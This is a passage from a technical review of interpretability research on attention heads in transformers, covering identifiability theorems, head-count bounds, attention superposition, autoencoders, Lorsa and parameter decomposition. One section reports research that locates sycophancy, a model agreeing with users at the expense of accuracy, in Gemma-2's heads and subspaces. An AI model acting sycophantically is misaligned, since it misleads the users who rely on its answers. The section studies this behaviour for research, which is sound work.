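The right-hand side describes two new heads, one that uses the sum of the old scores and one that uses their difference. Without a softmax, we could replace the old heads with these and get the same output on every input, as long as the new heads stay within the rank limit. Each new head may need as many dimensions as both old heads combined, so it fits into 64 dimensions only if the old heads left enough of their dimensions unused or shared enough of them. With a softmax, the replacement fails because the softmax of a sum of scores is not the sum of the softmaxes.

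*Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) works out which sets of weights give the same function when attention has no softmax and each layer has one head. In a single layer, multiplying the scores by a nonzero constant and dividing the values by it leaves the function unchanged. If the head's QK and value matrices both have rank one, the function also stays the same when the direction used to score a token is swapped with the direction copied from it, so the outputs don't determine which property sets the score and which is copied. Adding the softmax rules out both changes, because the outputs of a single layer then determine its QK and value matrices, unless the layer always outputs zero. Multiplying the scores by a constant, for example, now makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter.

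Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that if a layer of several softmax heads outputs zero on every input, and no two heads have the same QK matrix, then every head's OV matrix must be zero. Heads with different QK matrices therefore can't cancel each other out on every input, so two layers with the same outputs on every input must have the same heads, except for their order and the basis inside each one. The proof requires the heads to use all their dimensions, which almost all choices of weights satisfy. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) likewise concludes that two such layers must have the same number of heads, outside a negligible set of weights.

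In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) give a method for recovering the heads from the outputs, which also shows why the theorem holds. They feed the layer one copy of a vector u followed by m copies of another vector q. If a head's attention to u is r times its attention to a single q, its attention weight on u is r/(m + r). Suppose r is 1 for one head and 3 for the other, and both write the same vector. With one copy of q, their weights on u are 0.5 and 0.75, totalling 1.25. Two identical heads with r = 5/3 would have weights of 0.625 each and the same total. With ten copies, however, the original heads' weights total 1/11 + 3/13 = 0.322, while the identical heads' weights total 0.286.

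For a layer with H different heads, 2H values of m are enough to separate the heads' contributions for almost any choice of u and q. Kim and Kim then use further inputs to match contributions from the same head. A layer with 12 heads and 768 dimensions would need about 28 million inputs, none longer than 25 vectors. When heads have equal QK matrices, the method recovers only the sum of their values.

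So an attention layer's complete input-output behaviour almost always determines its heads, but a task doesn't determine that complete behaviour. The theorems use every possible input, including sequences of vectors that no text produces, whereas training covers a limited set of texts and measures only the network's final predictions. Two layers can agree closely on all the training data and still be different functions with different heads. Even the two pairs of heads above differ by only 0.036 at ten copies of q. Kim and Kim also show that when heads are nearly alike, a very small error in the measured outputs can cause an arbitrarily large error in the recovered heads.

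These results also concern single layers. Henry and colleagues conjecture that in a deep network of softmax attention layers with one head each, the only ways to change the weights without changing the computation are the change of basis within a head and a change of basis between layers that the next layer undoes. They checked the number of free dimensions numerically in small two-layer networks. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) still lists the general question for deep, non-linear attention as open.

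### How many heads does a task need?

A task can require a minimum number of heads without saying what each should do. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, prove this for the exclusive-or (XOR) of n bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. In their set-up, H heads read the bits and add their outputs together, and the sign of a polynomial of degree D in the result gives the answer. Any layer that gets every input right must satisfy

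D × H ≥ n

With eight bits, a linear readout (D = 1) needs at least eight heads and a quadratic one needs at least four. Hsu and Xu also construct a working layer for every combination that satisfies the inequality, so the bound is tight.

The proof is short when each bit's attention and value depend only on whether it is 0 or 1. If k of the n bits are 1, the weighted sum of the values and the total of the weights are both linear in k, and each head outputs their ratio. Putting H such ratios over a common denominator gives polynomials in k of degree at most H, and the readout raises the degree to at most D × H. The correct answer flips every time k increases by one, so it flips n times between k = 0 and k = n. A polynomial can change sign at most as many times as its degree, so D × H must be at least n.

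Two heads are enough to compute the XOR of two bits with a linear readout. One head can compute whether at least one bit is 1 and the other whether both are, and the readout subtracts the second result from the first. One head is not enough, as Viswanathan had already shown, because its outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie on the straight line between its outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Hsu and Xu's other example is finding both the smallest and largest numbers in a list. A single head followed by a linear classifier can easily find either one alone. Giving larger numbers more attention helps find the largest but makes the smallest hard to detect. A single head can still support both tasks, but its value vectors need exponentially more dimensions or precision than those of two heads.

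Such bounds depend heavily on what processes the layer's output. A head followed by a sufficiently large neural network can approximate almost any function if its vectors have enough dimensions or precision, and real transformers usually have an MLP after each attention layer. The bounds also depend on where the answer must appear. Hsu and Xu describe a task from Tesfaye and colleagues in which the input is two items, a number indicating which one to return, and a final marker. One head with a linear classifier can't produce the answer at the marker, but the impossibility proof doesn't apply if the answer may appear at the number's position.

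### Several computations in one network

To test whether a known computation determines what each head does, researchers need data that requires several known computations at once. *Transformers learn factored representations* describes such data, which Shai and his co-authors generated by running five hidden processes, called factors, in parallel. Three were Mess3 processes, with three possible tokens each, and two were Bloch Walks, with four. Both kinds require an observer to track a two-dimensional state. At each step, the five outputs together determined a single token, one of 3³ × 4² = 432, and nothing in the token marked which part came from which factor.

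An observer could track all five factors jointly, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or separately, which takes two dimensions per factor, or 10 in total. When the factors are independent, tracking them separately loses no information. If one factor is in state A with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, the probability that both are in state A is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the observer doesn't need to store it.

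The trained transformers used the separate representation. About 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, compared with the 135 that a joint representation would have needed. Linear maps recovered the expected geometry of each factor, and the factors lay in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream. Shai and his co-authors found similar results in wider models, whose 480 dimensions were enough to hold the joint representation. When they made the factors slightly dependent, the models still learned the separate representation early in training and added dimensions later. *Beliefs in feedback* proves that beliefs about two agents that respond to each other also stay separable, provided the agents' hidden states start uncorrelated.

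*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper from a workshop at ICML 2026, reports an experiment in which transformers trained on factored processes of this kind did not always give each factor its own head, even though the factors were independent and had their own subspaces. A head may specialise in one factor, several heads may combine to update one factor, or one head may contribute to several factors. These arrangements are all possible because the correct update for each factor constrains only the heads' combined contribution to that factor's subspace.

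### Exact sums from illegible heads

In an invented example, two independent Mess3 processes, F and G, have corrections to the belief that shrink by factors of 0.7 and 0.3 with each step back in the sequence. A single head can't make both corrections, because its one attention pattern would shrink them at the same rate. The obvious solution uses one head for F, with attention that decays by a factor of 0.7 per step, and another for G, with attention that decays by a factor of 0.3.

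The heads in this table do the same work differently. Head 1 writes F's corrections with a strength of 1.5 and G's with −0.5, and head 2 swaps the two strengths.

| Steps back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of head 1 | 0.400 | 0.210 | 0.126 | 0.082 |
| Attention of head 2 | 0.600 | 0.210 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| Total contribution to F | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.147 | 0.103 |
| Total contribution to G | 0.700 | 0.210 | 0.063 | 0.019 |

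For example, the contribution to F at distance 0 is 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. One total is multiplied by exactly 0.7 at each step and the other by exactly 0.3, but neither head's attention decays at a constant rate, and both heads write to both subspaces. Someone who studied only head 1 would see an irregular decay and a confusing mixture of outputs, even though the layer performs two simple, independent computations exactly.

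To deal with such cases, the workshop paper introduces *effective subspace attention*, a single number that combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits write into a given subspace. In the notation used earlier, one way to write such a number for factor F is

E_F(d, s) = Σ_h A(h; d, s) · u_F(s)ᵀ · W_OV(h) · x(s)

Here u_F(s) is a unit vector in F's subspace, in the direction of the correction that the token at s requires. The formula multiplies each head's attention from d to s by how much the head writes in that direction, and sums over heads. In the table, the totals for F and G are E_F and E_G, up to a constant. They stay the same if we replace these two heads with one specialised head per factor. Unlike an ordinary attention weight, effective subspace attention can be negative, so it can also describe a Mess3 process with x above 1/3.

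The workshop paper reports that this quantity recovers the theoretically predicted contributions even when the attention maps of individual heads can't be interpreted. However, a researcher must already know the subspace and the direction of each correction to use the formula above. The theory supplies both for a factored process, but not for ordinary text. The quantity also describes only what the layer writes, so it can't show whether later layers use that output.

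### What decides between specialised and shared heads?

According to the workshop paper, how the heads divide the work depends on the spectrum of the process (the eigenvalues that determine its decay rates), the number of heads available, and the course of training. The algebra of Mess3 shows how the first two can affect this division.

If the corrections for F and G both shrink by 0.55 per step, one head can update both factors, because it can use one attention pattern and write to two perpendicular subspaces. If the layer has a second head, the two heads might take one factor each or share both in any proportion, and the output would be the same. If the decay rates differ, one head is not enough, but the table shows that two heads with different patterns still needn't take one factor each.

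Having too few heads can also force factors to share a head. Suppose F's corrections are multiplied by 0.4 at each step and G's by −0.4, so that G's change sign every time. With three heads, one could handle F and the other two could handle G, one at even distances and one at odd distances. With two heads, the layer can still update both factors exactly if one head covers even distances and the other covers odd distances. Both heads write F's corrections with a positive sign, but G's are positive in the even head and negative in the odd head. No exact solution with two heads can give each factor its own head, because G alone needs two.

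When several divisions fit the data equally well, the network's initial weights and any other pressures during training determine which one it learns. Researchers could add such a pressure deliberately. An entry in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a penalty that pushes unrelated rules, such as "after 'keep … in', predict 'mind'", into separate heads. For each head, the penalty multiplies the nuclear norms of the QK and OV matrices, which measure roughly how many directions the matrices use and how strongly, and raises the product to a power between ½ and 1. If four equally strong rules share a head, both norms are about four times as large as for one rule, so with a power of ¾ the penalty is about 16^¾ = 8 times the penalty for one rule. Four separate heads would have a total penalty of only 4 times that amount. The resulting heads would be easier to read, but they would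 be separate because of the penalty, since the rules themselves don't require it.

There is some evidence that language models also divide the work in different ways. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares models trained from different random initial weights. The heads in the middle layers varied the most between runs, especially in deeper models, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. We would expect this if training constrains the sum more tightly than its parts. Yet in deeper layers, the unstable heads were more important to the model than other heads in the same layer. Weight decay, a standard training technique that keeps weights small, made the heads considerably more stable.

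Copying appears to be tied more closely to particular heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares the circuits that Pythia models use to copy tokens of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure but shared a core that contained most of the induction heads. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads with the standard induction attention pattern were in the core. An induction head has to find one particular earlier token in each text, so its attention is much harder to redistribute than attention that decays smoothly with distance. But the comparison is within each trained model, so it doesn't show that retraining would produce the same division.

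*Beyond Components* splits the matrices of single heads into perpendicular directions and reports that one head can contain several independent, superposed computations. Conversely, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* finds that most of the components it extracts from query and key matrices have weights in every head of the layer.

### Sycophancy in heads and subspaces

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three kinds of sycophancy in Google's Gemma-2 and looked for subspaces and heads responsible for each. They call the kinds passive affiliation (agreeing out of warmth), strategic ingratiation (agreeing to win approval) and defensive conflict avoidance (agreeing to avoid a dispute). They wrote 948 situations in which a user puts social pressure on the model, and ran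 each situation under four prompts, one persona prompt for each kind of sycophancy and one neutral prompt.

To isolate each kind, they subtracted the activation under the neutral prompt from the activation under the persona prompt for the same situation, then took the eight largest principal components of the differences. They added the average difference along these eight directions to the model's activations under the neutral prompt and measured how much of the full change in behaviour this produced. They also removed the directions under the persona prompt and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They scaled this change so that 0 means no more effect than removing random directions, and 1 means as much effect as zeroing the whole activation at that layer.

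| | Affiliation | Ingratiation | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the change produced by adding the directions | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Effect of removing the directions (layer 22) | 0.063 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Dedicated attention heads | Yes | No | No |

Ingratiation has the most compact representation, in that eight directions are enough to produce nearly all of it, but Jain and colleagues found no heads dedicated to it. It runs through the same general-purpose heads as conflict avoidance. Affiliation is less compact and does have specialised heads. So in this small comparison, how compactly a model represents a behaviour does not predict whether the behaviour has its own heads. (The abstract says that the three kinds "rely on distinct attention circuitry", but the detailed findings describe a largely shared set of heads and support this only for affiliation.)

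The model may treat ingratiation and conflict avoidance differently even if they share heads. Linear probes could tell all three kinds apart perfectly from layer 14 onwards, and a head can write different vectors when it reads different ones. But all three kinds involve agreeing with the user, and Jain and colleagues found that one shared direction dominates their representations. Tasks with less in common may share fewer heads. In the circuits that Li and Subramani compared, for example, heads appeared mainly in the parts specific to one task.

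The probes might just detect which persona prompt the model received, so Jain and colleagues also wrote situations that suggest each kind of sycophancy without a persona. New probes trained on these situations reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. Probes trained on one set of situations did not work well on the other, but correcting for an average offset raised their accuracy to 81.7% at layer 22, so the two sets of representations overlap only partly.

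The small effect of removing the eight directions is harder to interpret. The model may also store the information in other directions, as Jain and colleagues suggest. But they removed the directions only at the last token and in one layer at a time. The persona prompt was still in the text, so heads in later layers could have attended to it and written the missing information back.

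## Can attention layers be divided into better units than heads?

A head may be a poor unit because it does several unrelated tasks, as the line-width head in Haiku seems to, or because it shares one task with other heads, as Haiku's counting heads do. Researchers have therefore tried dividing attention layers into other units, some spanning several heads and others subdividing a single head. The layers that build and compare curves are a hard test for any such unit, because a method that describes a layer as a long list of small parts may split a curve into pieces.

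### Two heads and one set of rules

A skip-trigram is a rule such as "after 'keep … in', predict 'mind'". Elhage and colleagues found that a single head can't follow both this rule and "after 'keep … at', predict 'bay'" without errors. In May 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which some conflicting skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. When there were more rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers called this attention head superposition, by analogy with the superposition of features, and warned that studying a head alone could be misleading.

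They didn't yet know how the heads followed the rules. In July 2023, researchers at Anthropic worked out the method for a simpler model, in which two heads follow a large number of such rules perfectly. Suppose the rules are "after 0 … 1, predict 4" and "after 0 … 2, predict 5". Head A always attends to the current token and raises the score of whatever would come next if a 0 had appeared earlier. Head B attends to the 0 if there is one, and otherwise to the current token. It copies nothing from a 0, but from the current token it copies the exact opposite of what head A writes. If each head changes scores by 10, the results are:

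| Text | Head A | Head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +10 for token 4 | nothing | +10 for token 4 |
| 1, with no earlier 0 | +10 for token 4 | −10 for token 4 | nothing |
| 0 … 2 | +10 for token 5 | nothing | +10 for token 5 |
| 2, with no earlier 0 | +10 for token 5 | −10 for token 5 | nothing |

Whether this is superposition depends on what we count. If we count each rule as a function, a layer whose two heads follow fifty rules has far more functions than heads. But we can also describe the layer as having two functions, proposing a continuation and canceling it unless a 0 is present. Then there are as many functions as heads, and the layer combines them by ordinary addition. The second description is much shorter and explains why more rules don't require more heads. The researchers said they were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word.

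In the trained models, the heads divided the rules between them instead of splitting into a proposer and a canceller as in the table. For example, head A might propose for token 1 and cancel for token 2, while head B does the reverse. Each head then looks like a mixture of the two roles, but their sum is unchanged. So a function can be distributed over several heads even when the layer has no more functions than heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the word "superposition" only for layers with more functions than heads.

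*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* presents a second toy model, which also drew criticism. In its task, the answer depends on two earlier tokens. The model's two heads learned to rank the possible tokens in opposite orders, so that together they attended to both, and only the right answer got support from both heads. However, a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve the task. The writer of a later reply, apparently one of the people who built the model, accepted much of the criticism and was less impressed by the work in retrospect.

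A later entry in the Transformer Circuits Thread tests attention superposition with a known number of functions. Its target outputs come from five attention heads whose fixed random weights and random attention patterns are both sparse (mostly zeros). A model with fewer heads learns to reproduce those outputs, and its solutions have a geometry much like that of features in superposition. Knowing the number of functions makes this better evidence that attention superposition is possible, but it doesn't show that language models use it.

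*Gated Attention Blocks* describes an early attempt to undo the sharing by training a modified attention layer to match the original layer's outputs, with a penalty that favours simple attention circuits. On skip-trigram data, the modified layer assigned each rule to a single head. The result is easy to read, but if the original layer worked by proposing and cancelling, the replacement produces the same outputs by a different method. This concern also applies to larger replacements.

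### Dividing what the heads write

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues applied this method to attention layers in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). In GPT-2 small, they joined the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into one vector and trained an autoencoder on it.

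Each direction in the dictionary then has one slice of 64 numbers for each head. A head's share of the feature is the length of its slice divided by the sum of the lengths of all twelve slices. If three slices have lengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the others are zero, those three heads have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. A feature can therefore belong to one head or to several, and the researcher doesn't have to decide which in advance.

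In GPT-2 small, rebuilding one layer's output took an average of 3 to 21 active features, depending on the layer, and preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. Kissane and colleagues judged about 80% of the features they sampled interpretable, but they sampled only 30 per layer. Many were very specific. One feature in a small two-layer model was active on the second X in texts of the form "X board … X", where an induction head would predict "board". In a million tokens, they found 68 places that fitted this pattern but did not activate the feature. They read all 68, and "board" was clearly a bad prediction in each.

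For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, they then examined the ten features with the largest share from that head, and estimated that at least 90% of heads have several unrelated jobs. This covers the whole model, unlike the case studies of individual heads. But the estimate depends on a person's judgment of which features are related. For example, hundreds of features are like the one for "board", and a head with ten of them could be doing a single job, induction.

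The features also made the head-level account more precise by helping to distinguish heads with the same label. Some induction heads in GPT-2 small respond mainly when a long stretch of text repeats, and others when only a short stretch does. Kissane and colleagues confirmed the difference with separate tests.

An autoencoder of this kind would split a circle among several features. Each feature has a fixed direction and its activation can't be negative, so covering a circle takes at least three. If they point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the point at 40 degrees is 1.14 times the first plus 0.74 times the second. These three features can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, but a larger dictionary could give each small arc its own feature, so that fewer are active at once. Ten features cover Haiku's character-count curve in much this way. The angles between the directions still preserve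 the shape, but a list of features and their shares doesn't show it. Kissane and colleagues report no test on a layer known to write a curve.

The pieces might sometimes be part of the network itself. The May 2023 update from Anthropic also describes a toy network that had to represent positions around a circle. The network tended to use a set of discrete units as the researchers changed how finely it had to distinguish positions. They point to a similar case in a vision model, where about ten neurons each respond to curves in a different range of orientations. But they call these results extremely preliminary and suspect that the finest divisions came from a failure of training.

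### Replacing the layer with many simple heads

Autoencoder features describe what a layer writes but not where it attends. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe units that include both. Each of their units has a direction it reads at the source position, a direction it writes at the destination, and an attention pattern that is a weighted combination of the original heads' patterns:

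P_i(d, s) = Σ_h c_ih · A(h; d, s)

Each unit i has its own weights c_ih, which may be negative. For example, a unit could have a weight of 0.7 on one head and 0.5 on another, or a positive weight on one and a negative weight on another to attend to the difference.

Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 such units on an 18-layer transformer. To test for attention superposition, they trained a second version in which each unit could use only one head. At the same accuracy, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active units. Its units also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers regard these results as moderate evidence that functions are spread over heads. Some of the difference may arise because the first version has more parameters. Functions could also be spread over heads without outnumbering them.

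Units may also span multiple layers. One autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together matched the accuracy of separate autoencoders for each layer with about half as many active features. A method that divides one attention layer at a time could therefore split a single function in two, just as an analysis of one head at a time could.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the layer with heads that have their own attention patterns. They call the replacement Lorsa. Each Lorsa head writes along a single direction w_o, in an amount

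z(d) = Σ_s A(d, s) · (w_v · x(s))

where w_v is the one direction it reads from each source. At every position, only the heads with the largest z contribute to the output. Training adjusts all the heads so that their sum matches the original layer's output.

| In each layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
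| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, relative to the original layer | 8 times | 8 times |

Giving every Lorsa head its own query and key matrices would take too many parameters, so groups of 64 heads in Pythia and 128 in Llama share them. As He and colleagues point out, such a group is almost an ordinary head whose output dimensions can switch on and off separately. Lorsa therefore keeps the basic form of a head, but has eight times as many attention patterns and splits the information moved by each pattern into separate parts.

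He et al. found cleaner versions of several known heads in Pythia, including induction heads and name movers. They also used a language model to score how well short descriptions predicted when the units were active. In 24 comparisons with autoencoder features of the same size, Lorsa heads scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

About 25% of the Lorsa heads corresponded to functions spread over several of the original heads. One performs induction only for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5. Both are induction heads, so labelling them individually would have been broadly correct. Most of the units, the other 75%, seem to fit mainly within one head. If so, heads are a useful way to divide attention layers, even though some functions span several of them.

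This estimate describes a trained replacement, though, which can have structure that the original lacks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes this objection to all methods that imitate part of a model with a wider network of a different design. Such a network can compute things that the original could not, so it can produce the same outputs through a different mechanism.

Lorsa's arithmetic heads in Llama are the most relevant evidence on the question about curves. Given "36+62=", three of them move information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Three other heads do the same for 62. The last digit runs through a cycle of ten values, and the last-digit heads respond to overlapping arcs of it, much as the count features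 respond to overlapping ranges of Haiku's curve. A Lorsa head can write only along a line, so no single head could carry a whole circle. He et al. report the ranges but no test of whether the original heads move a point on a circle, which Lorsa would have split among several heads, or a set of discrete facts.

### Dividing the attention score

The HeadVis study expanded attention scores into sums over pairs of features to look for the functions a head performs on ordinary text. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had used the same expansion, which they call QK attribution, to explain particular answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

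They combine it with a measure of how much each head matters to a particular effect. Suppose a feature with direction v_s and strength a_s at the source influences a feature with direction v_t and strength a_t in the next layer. Head h's part of this influence is

a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ · W_OV(h) · v_s) · A(h; d, s)

A researcher can use these numbers to find the heads that carried the influence, then list the largest feature pairs in those heads' scores to see why they attended there.

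One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads responsible attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from these heads' input at "Sally". Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other names typical of aunts. They had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when they held all the other heads' attention patterns fixed. They suspect that later heads compensate when their attention patterns are not fixed, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

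If the text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" instead of "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt Mary", two independent matches direct attention to "Sue". One pairs the final "Mary" with the token after the earlier "Mary", as in ordinary induction. The other pairs features for the names of aunts and uncles, which are present at both positions. The cross terms, such as "Mary" paired with the name of an aunt, contribute little. A single attention score can therefore combine more than one reason to attend to the same position.

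These pairs are smaller than a head, and several heads can use the same pair, but each score still belongs to one head. The method also explains only the scores. A head attends to a token because that token scores higher than the others, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find out why the other tokens scored lower.

For a boundary head in Haiku, this expansion would replace one rotation with a table of count and width features. If we sort the features by the numbers they represent, the large entries should form a band in which each count matches a slightly larger width. The band shows that one rule covers the whole range. Kamath and colleagues display the pairs in a list sorted by size, which would scatter the band's entries.

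### Dividing each head separately

There is a way to divide a head's score without training a dictionary. Singular value decomposition writes the combined query-key matrix of a 64-dimensional head as at most 64 terms, so that

score(d, s) = Σ_k σ_k · (u_k · x(d)) · (v_k · x(s))

where the directions u_k are perpendicular to each other, as are the v_k, and σ_k gives the strength of each term. Any matrix has such a decomposition, so its existence says nothing about whether the terms mean anything.

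In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when a head's singular vectors align with features. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and to attend when one specific feature was at the destination and another was at the source. After training, these two features lined up with the head's first pair of singular vectors, and the head had only one large singular value. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, each of the 40 features in those pairs lined up with its own singular vector. The pairs with the highest target scores lined up first.

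Two pressures seem to produce this. To detect one pair of features and ignore others, the matrix has to send the second feature's direction towards the first's and away from everything else, which makes the two directions a pair of singular vectors. Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, so several features can line up with them only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. The need to store features accurately pushes them towards being perpendicular, because perpendicular features don't interfere with one another. Franco and colleagues prove exact alignment for one pair when the stored features spread evenly in all directions, and approximate alignment when the features interfere only slightly.

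Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2 and Pythia in advance, so the test in these models was indirect. If a head's features line up with its singular vectors, a few of the 64 terms should account for a large attention score, and they do. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the toy model, because a few terms could dominate for another reason. The toy results also cover only heads that detect no more pairs than they have dimensions. A head with more than 64 features of interest on one side couldn't give each its own perpendicular direction.

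These results support keeping heads as units and dividing them further. They also suggest a better way to handle a curve than cutting it into arcs. For example, the simplified boundary head rotates a circle of counts by 16 degrees to match it with a circle of widths. If it also multiplies the result by 3, both singular values are 3 and the corresponding vectors span the whole plane of the circle, so the decomposition finds that plane.

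It doesn't determine the axes within the plane, though, because any perpendicular pair works equally well. When the rotated count and the width are both at 100 degrees, the score is 3. With horizontal and vertical axes, the two terms contribute 0.09 and 2.91. With the axes turned by 100 degrees, the terms contribute 3 and 0. Neither term means anything alone, so a researcher has to notice that the two values of σ are equal and treat the terms as one unit. Franco and colleagues allow for features that occupy several singular directions, but each feature in their toy model has only one direction, and they don't test a circle.

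### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into pieces that can each span multiple heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from Goodfire, applies a new version called adversarial parameter decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each attention layer has six heads of 128 dimensions.

The method writes every weight matrix, apart from the embedding and unembedding, as a sum of rank-one pieces. Such a piece, U Vᵀ, measures how far its input points along one direction V and writes that amount along another direction U. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces don't have to be perpendicular, unlike singular vectors. A matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, and the method looks for one with four properties:

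- The pieces add up to the original weights. A remainder covers any small difference, and the training penalises its size.
- On any given input, the model needs as few pieces as possible.
- The model gives the same output whichever unneeded pieces someone removes, and in whatever combination.
- Each piece is as simple as possible. It has rank one, and a further penalty discourages pieces that are needed very often, since these may combine several mechanisms.

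The third property is the most demanding. For each piece and each token, a separate network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1. The researchers may then multiply the piece by any number from g to 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 has to stay as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, weakened or removed. Some multipliers are random. Others are adversarial, meaning that an optimiser chooses them to change the model's output as much as possible. Training adjusts the pieces and importances so that even the adversarial multipliers change the output little.

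A simpler test that removed all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would miss pieces that cancel each other. If one piece raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, so the test would let us call both unneeded. The adversary can remove just the first, which lowers the score by 5, so both have to count as needed. The two heads that follow skip-trigrams are both working when there is no 0 in the text, but their outputs cancel in this way.

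The same requirement prevents a decomposition from becoming a lookup table. Otherwise, one could invent a separate piece for each training example, mark only that piece as important there, and reproduce every output without learning anything about the network. In practice, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the method's capacity was increased eightfold, whereas the number of features in dictionaries that imitate MLP layers grew roughly in proportion to their capacity.

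The main decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 are needed at each token. Running the model with only the needed pieces raises its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces therefore account for much, but not all, of what the model does.

They also don't fully satisfy the third property. The researchers measured how far an adversary could shift the model's predictions by changing supposedly unneeded pieces. They used the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so changing some combinations of these pieces affects the predictions a lot. The researchers doubt that perfect robustness is desirable, because an adversary can also add up many tiny, irrelevant effects, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

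### One pair of pieces in several heads

Each piece of the query matrix has a single reading direction V, while its writing direction U has a separate slice for each head. The same is true of the key matrix. Multiplying the two sums together gives head h's score, up to scaling:

score_h(d, s) = Σ_c Σ_c′ (V_Q,c · x(d)) · (U_Q,c(h) · U_K,c′(h)) · (V_K,c′ · x(s))

This is again a sum over pairs, but now each pair consists of two pieces of weights. The first factor measures how strongly query piece c responds to the destination, and the last measures how strongly key piece c′ responds to the source. Only the middle factor differs between heads, so one pair can affect several heads at once by different amounts. For example, if the first factor is 2, the last is 3, and the middle factor is 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 in three heads, the pair adds 3, 1.2 and −0.6 to their scores. This multiplies the weight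 on that source by about 20, 3.3 and 0.55, before each head's softmax makes its weights sum to one.

The model uses rotary position encoding, so the middle factor also depends on the distance between the two tokens. The same two pieces can increase attention to nearby tokens but have no effect on attention to more distant ones, or reduce it.

The most detailed example is attention to the previous token. In the second layer (layer 1, counting from 0), head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so the usual methods would label it a previous-token head. Other heads in the layer also attend to that token a lot. In the decomposition, one query piece and one key piece account for all of this attention, and they are needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Both have their largest weights in head 1 and substantial weights in other heads, and together they raise attention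 scores most strongly for nearby tokens.

When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on this attention. But the original query piece also works with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together they direct several heads to the last boundary in the text, so removing the query piece disrupts that behaviour too. To test the original pair alone, the researchers left out only its term and recalculated the attention patterns. This also removed attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

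There is good evidence that these heads share part of their mechanism, but it is less clear that they form one unit. Suppose each head had its own query weights for finding the previous token, all reading the same direction V. Those weights would form a rank-one matrix when stacked together, so the method could store them as a single piece. Removing that piece would affect every head, just as in the experiment. The piece would be the same whether we call this one mechanism in several heads or several mechanisms with a common input.

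If the heads all moved the same information, they would be redundant, but if they moved different information, they might work like one larger head, sharing an attention pattern so that the layer can move more than 128 dimensions of information from the previous token. The researchers compared the subspaces that the heads' OV circuits read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data varies. The subspaces the heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, while those they wrote to overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly more. This is some evidence that the heads read different information, but the researchers call the effects very weak, and an overlap close to chance doesn't show what any head carries.

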